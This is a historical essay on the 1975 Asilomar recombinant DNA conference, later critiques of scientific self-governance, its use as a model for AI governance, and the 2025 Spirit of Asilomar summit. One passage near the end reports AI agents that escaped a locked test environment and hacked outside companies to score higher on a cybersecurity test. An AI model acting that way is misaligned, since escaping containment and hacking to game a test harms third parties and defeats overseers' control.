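# The 2025 Spirit of Asilomar summit and scientific self-governance in biotechnology and AI

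## The 1975 conference and the rules that came from it

The summit "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" brought about 300 people to the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, from 23 to 26 February 2025 to discuss how biotechnology should develop and who should govern it. Its organisers looked back to 1975, when molecular biologists who had paused some of their own experiments met at the same site to write safety rules for them. The biologist and historian Matthew Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025) that people often cite the 1975 meeting as an example of science regulating itself. This is usually called self-governance, which means that researchers set and keep the limits on their own work, with or without later backing from the state.

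The rules concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. One enzyme cuts the DNA at a particular sequence and a second seals the pieces together. The researcher then puts the result into a bacterium, often as part of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign DNA too. This produces as many copies of a single gene as the researcher needs, and possibly the protein it codes for. Manufacturers now make insulin this way. The copying also frightened people. Cobb recalls in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist who helped to organise the 1975 conference, warned beforehand that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

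### From one experiment to a moratorium

The worry began with one experiment planned in the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg worked on SV40, a monkey virus that could make hamster cells grow out of control. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacterium would copy the viral genes for study. After she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a possible cancer virus might escape and spread among people. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the objection at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

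According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg did not plan to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. But Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces Mertz's doctoral work step by step and finds that its purpose was to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*. Mertz permanently abandoned the project. She later recalled thinking that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

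In January 1973 Berg and others held a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar, on tumour viruses and laboratory safety. Nearly 100 scientists came, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history, and they discussed habits such as sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. They did not agree on how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save, while Berg compared doing nothing to Russian roulette. Berg then had the laboratory's staff tested, and all of them carried antibodies to SV40. Nobody had fallen ill, but the results showed that the virus had been escaping from the glassware.

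Meanwhile the technique was becoming easy. Mertz and a Stanford colleague, Ronald Davis, had shown in 1972 that an enzyme called *Eco*RI leaves "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from two sources join easily. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to build plasmids with antibiotic-resistance genes and grow them in *E. coli*. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then did the same with frog DNA. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after it had worked.

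Boyer described the plasmid result at a research conference in June 1973, and the graduate students there pressed the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to write to the US National Academy of Sciences (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). The Academy handed the question to Berg. By then other laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

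In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They called for a moratorium (an agreed pause) on two kinds of experiment. One was building plasmids that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also urged caution with animal DNA in general, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international conference. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

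According to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory complied, although nobody had the power to make them. But the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann reported hearing a colleague complain that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and were now keeping everyone else out.

### The conference and the lawyers' warning

The 1975 conference ran from 24 to 27 February. Between 140 and 150 people attended, nearly all of them scientists and almost a third from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. Three working groups, on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, had drafted proposals in advance. The participants were slow to agree. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines, and objected that nobody could measure the risks. Stanley Falkow of the plasmid group later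 complained that virologists had dominated the discussion and that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with bacteria.

On the last evening, the lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. Alex Capron, then a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told them, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," and said that was a social decision. Capron recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers also warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, others who knew and cared less about the research would step in. The organisers wrote a statement through the night and presented it in the morning, and nearly everyone accepted it. In Cobb's reading, most participants were moved by fear that federal rules would be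 harsher than their own. If so, the threat of outside regulation was part of how self-governance worked here from the start.

### How the statement worked

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) bases its recommendations on two principles. Researchers should plan containment (the measures that keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory) when they design an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

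Containment came in two forms. Physical containment meant airlocks, safety cabinets and careful habits. Biological containment meant using hosts (the bacteria that receive the DNA) and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry it in) too weak to survive or spread outside. The organisers thought the biological barriers the more important of the two. They set out four grades:

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
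|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special hosts |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the recipient appreciably more harmful | No mouth pipetting, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing vectors, with safer ones as they appear |
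| Moderate | A real chance of an agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Hosts and vectors with an appreciably impaired capacity to multiply outside |
| High | Possible harm that could be severe | Airlocks, changes of clothing, showers on exit, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors that grow only in the laboratory |

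Under the 1975 rules, a researcher who wanted to cut up a monkey's DNA at random and copy the fragments in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. Berg and colleagues reasoned that the DNA of monkeys and other warm-blooded animals was more likely than other DNA to contain viruses able to infect people. For frog DNA, a low-risk laboratory was enough, together with the safest host and vector available, unless the animal made a known toxin or virus. Low-risk containment was also enough for a monkey gene once the researcher had purified it, knew its function and could judge it harmless.

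Some experiments fell outside the scale because the conference judged them too dangerous for the containment then available. Scientists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copy genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

The organisers admitted that the scheme had a weak basis. They called the first risk estimates "intuitive", and the weakened bacteria on which the moderate and high grades depended were still under development. The scheme gave scientists a way to act before the risks were known and revise the rules later. It was not binding, and until governments produced their own codes, the organisers could only urge individual scientists to use the statement as a guide.

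### From a guide to a condition of funding

The NIH issued guidelines that became binding on 23 June 1976 for its own laboratories and for everyone who worked on its grants and contracts. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The NIH committee kept the principle of matching containment to risk but rated physical and biological containment on separate scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required the airlocks and showers used for the deadliest pathogens. Today's biosafety levels, four graded sets of laboratory precautions, follow the same pattern. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and EK2 covered strains so weakened that on average only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required researchers to confirm the safety of such strains by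 feeding them to animals.

The rules were not law, but other federal agencies agreed to make the researchers they funded follow them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). An agency could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on the subject by 1978, but none passed. Private companies could choose whether to comply.

Tying the rules to funding gave them force but did not prevent every breach. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF, racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi finds that the group kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory in those years wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, lawfully avoided the need for a P4 laboratory. The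 guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of natural DNA, so its scientists had the insulin gene synthesized chemically.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again in January 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By early 1978 researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Those studies were done under containment, so they could not show by themselves whether it was necessary, but there was also independent evidence. Biologists had discovered that stretches of non-coding DNA, called introns, interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove introns, so raw animal DNA was unlikely to do much inside *E. coli*. According to Distillations, the guidelines became optional in 1981, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) states that every institution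 with NIH funding must still follow them.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

Companies had to follow the rules of the towns where they built. In 1976 Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents that included a nun, an engineer, physicians and clerical workers. They heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they let the research go ahead under conditions somewhat stricter than the NIH's. Cambridge became the first US city to pass a law on recombinant DNA.

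By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that the rules helped. A young company needed building permits, drains and investors, and could lose any of them if the neighbours became alarmed. In a town without rules, each new building might restart the whole argument. In Cambridge, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already been through that argument, and a company could find out what it had to do. The arrangement faced a hard test in June 1982, while the biotechnology company Biogen was negotiating with the city over a larger plant. A Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president ended up sampling water from the sewers.

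How much the rules contributed to the cluster is unclear, since Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies anyway. But Scheffler's evidence counts against the assumption, common among scientists in the 1970s, that outside regulation would drive the work away.

### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore of MIT opened the 1975 conference for the organising committee and excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and biological warfare from discussion. Wider ethical questions also received little attention. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but decided not to. Science for the People, an activist group to which Signer belonged, sent an open letter calling for public participation. Brenner said most people read it and threw it away.

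The plasmid group tried to return weapons to the agenda by asking the conference to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers dropped the passage, and Baltimore explained that participants were split over whether it infringed the freedom of inquiry. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, had already opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. It had no provision for checking compliance.

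The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it. Before the conference met, it had begun a secret programme, code-named FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, describes how an organisation called Biopreparat hid the weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Graded containment was meant to help researchers avoid accidents and did not address states that made dangerous organisms deliberately.

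Commerce also stayed out of the discussion, although some participants knew about a pending patent application. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the call for a moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on their method on behalf of both universities. Berg found out shortly before the conference and feared that publicity would wreck the talks on safety. Robert Helling, a co-author of the original experiments, had refused to sign away a claim to the invention. He asked Cohen about the patent during the meeting, but Cohen would not discuss it. Cobb argues that if the news had come out, the whole attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick. When other scientists publicly challenged Cohen in 1976, the defence was that the patent would serve safety because Stanford would require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi studied the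 race to clone insulin that followed and found little evidence that this requirement worked.

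## How the 1975 conference became a model, and the case against it

People remember the 1975 conference in three competing ways. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos described them in a welcome address at the 2025 summit. In the first, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In the second, they disrupted their own research for no good reason. In the third, an elite protected its own interests by heading off regulation. The history gives some support to each, since every laboratory observed the moratorium, the feared organisms never appeared, and participants did want to avoid federal rules.

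The first version has had the most influence. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces how organisers in other fields adopted the Asilomar model, in which experts in a new technology pause their work, meet by invitation and agree on rules before governments act. The fields it lists are synthetic biology (the design of new biological systems), geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), human gene editing and AI.

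### Why its defenders think it worked

Paul Berg and David Baltimore both attributed the conference's success to its narrow agenda. The participants discussed only plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Both men thought such a meeting would be a poor way to settle the dispute over stem cells, where people disagree about more than science, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. An Asilomar-like process for stem cells apparently failed.

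Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, defend the record more broadly. They argue from the history of the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, although recent events had seemed to show otherwise. Those events included safety incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014 and a halt to funding for "gain of function" experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous. Baskin and colleagues credit researchers' willingness to pause exciting work, their concern for public health, and their openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. But they also call that openness unprecedented and never repeated, which weakens the case for using 1975 as a model, because its success may have depended on the people and circumstances of the time.

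Some of the scientists thought the exercise was a mistake. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the final statement, and Cohen and Boyer later criticised the process. Grace agrees that the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, but points out that a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions even if nothing happens. As a side benefit, the new rules forced scientists who were rushing into molecular biology from other fields to learn how to handle microbes, which they had not been trained to do.

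It is harder to know whether the process would have coped with a real danger. The weakened strains of *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. Those precautions would halve the harm if the organisms caused brief stomach aches, but if one outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month.

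Researchers were also poor judges of their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed colleagues who worried about other people's experiments but thought their own were safe. Robert Pollack, whose phone call to Berg had started the controversy, admitted he would probably have explained the danger away if it had threatened his own research.

### Who decides what to worry about

In 1974 Baltimore told an audience at MIT that the conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", as *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) recounts. Stevens and Newman, campaigners critical of commercial biotechnology, take up an argument made by the historian Charles Weiner. Scientists had widely discussed the social uses of their work since the Second World War, and Weiner complained that the 1975 conference narrowed this discussion to the safety of laboratory tools and so dealt with "the means,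 not the ends". Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, thought even the discussion of safety was too narrow, because participants assessed the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse.

Berg and Baltimore reply that a wider agenda would have wrecked the meeting. This is plausible, since the organisers doubted until the end that they would get agreement even on containment. It is a good reason to leave human genetic engineering out of a four-day conference on laboratory safety. But it leaves open where else people should have settled how to govern it, and who should have taken part.

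By 2000 some of the organisers had doubts. Alexander Capron, the lawyer who had told the 1975 participants that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits, organised a 25th-anniversary meeting. Many of the original organisers came, along with philosophers, historians, ethicists, legal scholars and officials. Blue and Hogan report that the attendees judged the old model no longer appropriate. Views on biotechnology were so polarised that consensus might be impossible. During the disputes over genetically modified food in the 1990s, assurances about safety had failed to answer people's commercial and ethical objections. Commercial interests in genetics had also grown, and the resulting conflicts of interest made it harder for scientists to present themselves as impartial. The attendees concluded that a broader range of people should take part before a technology came into use.

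Later organisers did bring in more ethicists and lawyers. The best-known example is a 2015 meeting that Berg helped to organise on human germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that later generations can inherit. The participants wanted an open discussion with ethicists about how to develop the technique safely. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead and made babies from edited embryos.

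The 1974 moratorium needed the consent of only a few laboratories, which all gave it, while the voluntary norm on embryo editing needed restraint from everyone able to do it, and one scientist broke it. The norm may still have restrained others. But the babies born from the edited embryos may pass the changes on to their own children, and no later agreement among scientists can undo that.

Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, objects even to the improved versions. Blue and Hogan summarise his 2015 argument that the model "gets democracy wrong". He argues that the public should shape a technology according to a shared idea of the public good, but that the Asilomar model lets scientists who may profit from the technology decide what the risks are and when the public should hear of them. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) adds the practical objection that self-governance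 may win scientists acquiescence and autonomy for a while, but has eventually bred distrust. The disputes over genetically modified food fit this account, although people also objected to the companies involved for reasons unrelated to the 1975 conference.

The best reply to Hurlbut is that the public cannot debate a hazard it has not been told about. In 1971 few people knew what Janet Mertz planned to do with SV40, and it took another biologist to see the danger. The scientists' agreement also did not prevent the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from reaching its own verdict. But the residents had a say because the city had legal powers, not because the scientists at Asilomar had offered them one.

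Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy programme at the University of Michigan, examines the model from the perspective of poorer and formerly colonised countries. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) summarises her editorial in *Science*. She argues that the 1975 conference reinforced the ideas that physical risk is the main concern and that only people with scientific expertise should guide the rules. When genetically modified crops arrived, people in the Global South raised different concerns. Civil society groups consulted farmers, some governments contested the companies' intellectual property rights, and some imposed moratoria or bans. Western scientists dismissed these responses and, in her view, lost a chance to earn trust in their own countries too.

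Much of Parthasarathy's argument concerns how scientists behaved after the conference, once they had heard the objections. It therefore still holds, even though it would be unfair to blame a meeting about gut bacteria for not foreseeing disputes over patented crops.

### From recombinant DNA to AI

Grace studied the 1975 conference to find out whether work on AI risk was hopeless. In 2015 sceptics could point to six features that made it look unpromising:

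- The danger was unfamiliar.
- Few eminent scientists were worried.
- The predictions were complicated.
- Many of the precautions would be useless if the danger was not real.
- There was little chance to learn from mistakes.
- People were acting fifteen years or more ahead.

Grace found that recombinant DNA was a reasonable match on four of these, though its risks were less novel. The two exceptions were scientists' concern and timing. Leading molecular biologists ran the 1975 effort, whereas AI researchers rarely ran such efforts when Grace was writing, and the biologists were dealing with experiments that were already possible. Both differences have since shrunk. By 2026 the chief scientists of several AI companies were publicly warning about systems they thought might be close.

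The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, followed the precedent closely when it held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar itself in January 2017. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers compiled proposals from existing reports, surveyed the attendees beforehand and had small groups revise the drafts on site. They kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

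This left 23, which the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists under research, ethics and longer-term issues. The fifth principle is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The twenty-second is that AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". But the principles are much vaguer than the 1975 statement. A biologist could look up the precautions for frog DNA in that statement, while an AI researcher could not use the principles to decide whether to train a given model.

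The institute called for a moratorium six years later, in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed, but no such pause followed. The biologists had stopped work before meeting to write rules, while the AI researchers agreed on principles and kept working. Blue and Hogan had rated the chance of a real moratorium as slim to none because stopping would cut into the companies' profits.

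Blue and Hogan think this whole effort promoted longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future, and so drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. They also object that the public had no part in setting the agenda and that the industry gained more control over its own regulation.

The first objection, that the principles focus on a distant future, is the weakest. Only five of the 23 are listed under "longer-term issues", and others deal with privacy, liberty and the use of AI in courts. The objection has also dated quickly, because AI companies now expect to automate their own research soon.

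Blue and Hogan also make some factual mistakes. They write that over 1,000 people attended the 2017 conference, but the organisers' page, Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), lists 157, one of them unidentified, and IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, says 150. The conference was therefore about the same size as the one in 1975. Blue and Hogan name Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were absent, but the caption to the group photograph lists her. Kate Crawford, whose critical work they cite, spoke on a panel about AI and law.

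The correct number strengthens their second objection, since a meeting of 150 invited guests is more exclusive than one of 1,000. The guest list supports the third objection. It included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor.

### How far the analogy holds

The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that agreement came more easily in 1975 because only a handful of laboratories could do the research. Few companies can build the most advanced AI models either, so numbers alone would not rule out an agreement. But many more companies have a stake in the rules. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

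The 1975 rules were enforced through NIH grants. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has the same leverage over them. Grace's study suggests that guidelines can work without that leverage. Private biotechnology companies were free to ignore the 1975 guidelines, yet followed them more rigorously than most universities. The companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

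Much therefore depends on what a company gives up by complying. A biotechnology company could continue its research after installing better containment, but an AI company that stops training models may lose its place to a competitor. Berg saw the general problem in 2008 and urged publicly funded scientists to work with the public on regulation as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominated a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late".

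The 1975 scheme also relied on containment. AI developers can guard a model's weights, the numbers that define it, but a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere. The policy institute RAND judged that protecting weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

The model itself may also escape. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training. A single company can therefore still stop for a while after a shock, but promising in advance to stop while competitors continue is much harder.

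### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made such a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, much as the 1975 statement tied containment to risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

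On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

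Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The company still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them can show strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can also pause whenever it sees fit.

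Anthropic says its earlier policy did some good. The company was able to introduce safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish such frameworks, much as the NIH made the 1975 recommendations conditions of funding. But the new laws, as Anthropic describes them, are about assessing and managing risks openly and do not oblige anyone to stop. Anthropic gave up the most demanding part of its policy, the promise to stop even if nobody else did.

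Five months later, on 28 July, employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal to the US government. Willison reports 1,324 signatories by early August. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development.

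At least five of the signatories had been at Asilomar in 2017, when the conference adopted its principle on self-improving AI: Amodei, Jack Clark, Anca Dragan, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Their 2026 request was very different from the biologists' 1974 letter, in which Berg and his colleagues announced a halt to some of their own experiments and asked others to join them. Baltimore hoped this would prevent government intervention. The AI employees did not commit to stopping any work, and they wanted the government to be involved. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that the laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

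## The February 2025 summit

Critics of the 1975 conference objected that a small group of scientists had chosen a narrow agenda and settled it among themselves. The organisers of the 2025 summit tried to answer both complaints by inviting a much wider range of people and giving them five large subjects instead of one. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, said at the opening that the summit was partly an effort to grapple with those criticisms. This makes it a rough test of whether a broader meeting can still reach decisions.

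### Who paid and who came

Campos planned the event with Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, and the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. Preparations took more than a year and included meetings in Houston, Paris and New York. According to the institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, the summit was that year's event in a conference series supported by a gift from Gordon Cain. Several Rice institutes and funds also contributed, and Stevens and Newman list the drug company Amgen and the research funder Schmidt Sciences among the supporters. The organisers said that funders did not directly influence the summit's design or aims. Stevens and Newman do not show that they did, but they cite Sheldon Krimsky's observation that scientists seldom think they are open to the influences that sway public officials.

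About 300 people from six continents attended. Besides biologists, they included social scientists, lawyers, former officials, conservationists, artists, members of Indigenous peoples, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops. Cobb, who took part in 2025, points out that nobody from China or the Global South attended the 1975 meeting. *The Future of Biotech Governance* (2025), published by the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB), an intergovernmental body, lists 16 ICGEB member states as represented at the 2025 summit.

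Roughly a fifth of the participants were Next Generation Leaders, the early-career group. Cernea Clark puts their number at 60, while Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who was one of them, puts it at 50. Kosmehl also writes in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025), a critical report on the event, that most participants worked in biotechnology and had trained in the United States, and that those from the Global South had no part in organising or structuring the working groups. The last claim is too strong, because Margaret Karembu, who directs the African biotechnology organisation ISAAA AfriCenter, chaired a group on communication. Karembu does recall being one of only a few Africans there.

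Only registered participants could attend the sessions. Journalists had to identify themselves, and the organisers encouraged them not to publish anything until the summit was over. Any working group could go off the record. Other visitors could see exhibits in the chapel where the 1975 conference had met. The organisers also planned for Next Generation Leaders to explain the issues to small groups standing outside the workshop rooms.

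### How the sessions worked

Each of the five themes had its own leaders and working groups:

| Theme | Main questions | Among those leading it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research and biological weapons | Which research is too risky, and how to strengthen the ban on weapons | David Relman, Andrew Weber |
| AI and biotechnology | Who should have access to data and models, and how to manage misuse | Yana Bromberg, Michael Imperiale, Russ Altman |
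| Synthetic cells | Which cells to build, if any, and what to do about mirror life | Researchers from the J. Craig Venter Institute |
| Biotechnologies beyond conventional containment | How to judge organisms meant for release | John Marken, Richard Murray |
| Framing biotechnology's future | Who benefits, who takes part and who tells the story | Jenny Molloy |

The groups met in parallel, and people could move between them. Karembu went from the communication group to one on the economics of biotechnology and then to the AI discussion next door. Joint sessions, which the organisers called "recombinations", brought different themes together, and everyone met regularly to hear about each group's progress. Unlike the 1975 meeting, the summit did not end with a vote. The groups drafted texts that participants revised and endorsed online over the following months.

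The summit was separate from a meeting at Asilomar that November, where seventy people discussed the oversight of neural organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. The Dana Foundation's *Toward global oversight of human neural organoid and assembloid research* describes the November meeting.

### Weapons and mirror life

Jon Cohen, who covered the summit for *Science*, reported broad agreement that researchers should not develop biological weapons or make mirror life. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quotes much of Cohen's report in a hostile commentary, *Spineless. Again*.

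The participants condemned biological weapons, which the organisers of the 1975 conference had declined to do. Yousif Shamoo, a Rice bioscientist in the pathogens group, argued that violations of the Biological Weapons Convention since then had made a new condemnation necessary. Christine Parthemore, who runs the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research organisation, also thought it was important for such a group to reaffirm the norm. Wain-Hobson finds this too easy, since hardly anyone would defend building such weapons. Even the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them, so a statement by scientists is unlikely to stop a determined government. At best, it might make biologists harder to recruit.

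Mirror life would consist of organisms, such as bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which might be useful as drugs. Nobody can build a whole mirror bacterium yet, and Wain-Hobson puts the danger perhaps a decade away.

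In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and dozens of other researchers warned in *Science* that nothing in nature might be able to fight a mirror cell. Immune defences recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and may not recognise reversed shapes. Adamala, who attended the summit, was among those calling for a moratorium.

Like Berg's letter of 1974, the appeal to ban mirror bacteria came from people who understood the field well enough to see the danger early. But it asked scientists to give up less, since a ban would stop almost nobody's current work, while Berg's colleagues gave up experiments they could have started at once. Wain-Hobson adds that the NIH had not taken a position on mirror life, so scientists could oppose it without contradicting their main funder. Kosmehl noted that the real discussion had taken place before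 the summit.

An agreement that was easy to reach may still be useful. Cobb argues that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it much harder to restrict later. The agreement was also firmer than Stevens and Newman had expected. They had complained that the advance materials focused more on how mirror-life research might proceed than on whether it should.

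That question remained, however. At a meeting in Washington in October 2025, scientists, ethicists and congressional staff discussed how oversight might develop along with the science, but not whether such work should ever happen, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*.

### Disagreement over AI

Cohen reported no consensus on AI, dangerous pathogens, synthetic cells or the use of engineered bacteria on farms.

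Bromberg, who studies biomedical informatics at Emory University, described two camps on AI, one that expected treatments for previously untreatable diseases and another that thought "we're going to blow up the world".

Altman, a Stanford bioengineer and no relation to OpenAI's chief executive, doubted that AI would help people make biological weapons. He said anyone who wanted to wreak havoc had far easier ways, such as a bomb. This argument is reasonable for attackers who do not care how they do harm, but weaker for those who have already chosen biology. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it set out to make weapons with recombinant DNA, so ease clearly did not determine its choice.

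Kosmehl heard a wider range of opinion in the sessions. Some participants thought AI was mostly hype and were reluctant to use it in their laboratories. Others already used it and worried that strangers would use their open-source tools to design pathogens. Some saw no new risk, and a small group opposed any regulation. One researcher predicted that AI would play a part in 90% of biotechnology development within a decade. That would widen the gap between companies and universities, because universities usually lack the computing power and data.

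Karembu left the summit with similar questions about ownership. The models under discussion had been trained on natural DNA sequences and could generate new ones, possibly with functions not found in nature. Participants could not say what risks, if any, these sequences carried, because nobody had much experience with them.

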